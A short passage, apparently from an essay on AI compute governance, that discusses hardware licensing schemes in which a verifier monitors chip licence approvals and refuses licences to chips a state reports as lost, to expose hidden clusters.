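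Baker and colleagues describe a milder arrangement in which a few of the owner's chips approve the licences and the verifier monitors all communication with them. The verifier would know about every licence but could not refuse one. This would help reveal hidden clusters, but it would not stop a state willing to be seen breaking the agreement.

The case for disablement is stronger when an owner reports chips as lost. A government could hide a secret cluster by claiming that some of its chips had gone missing, which would also keep inspectors from examining them. Aarne and Petrie propose verifiably refusing licences to those chips. If the chips really are lost, the owner gives up nothing it could have used.
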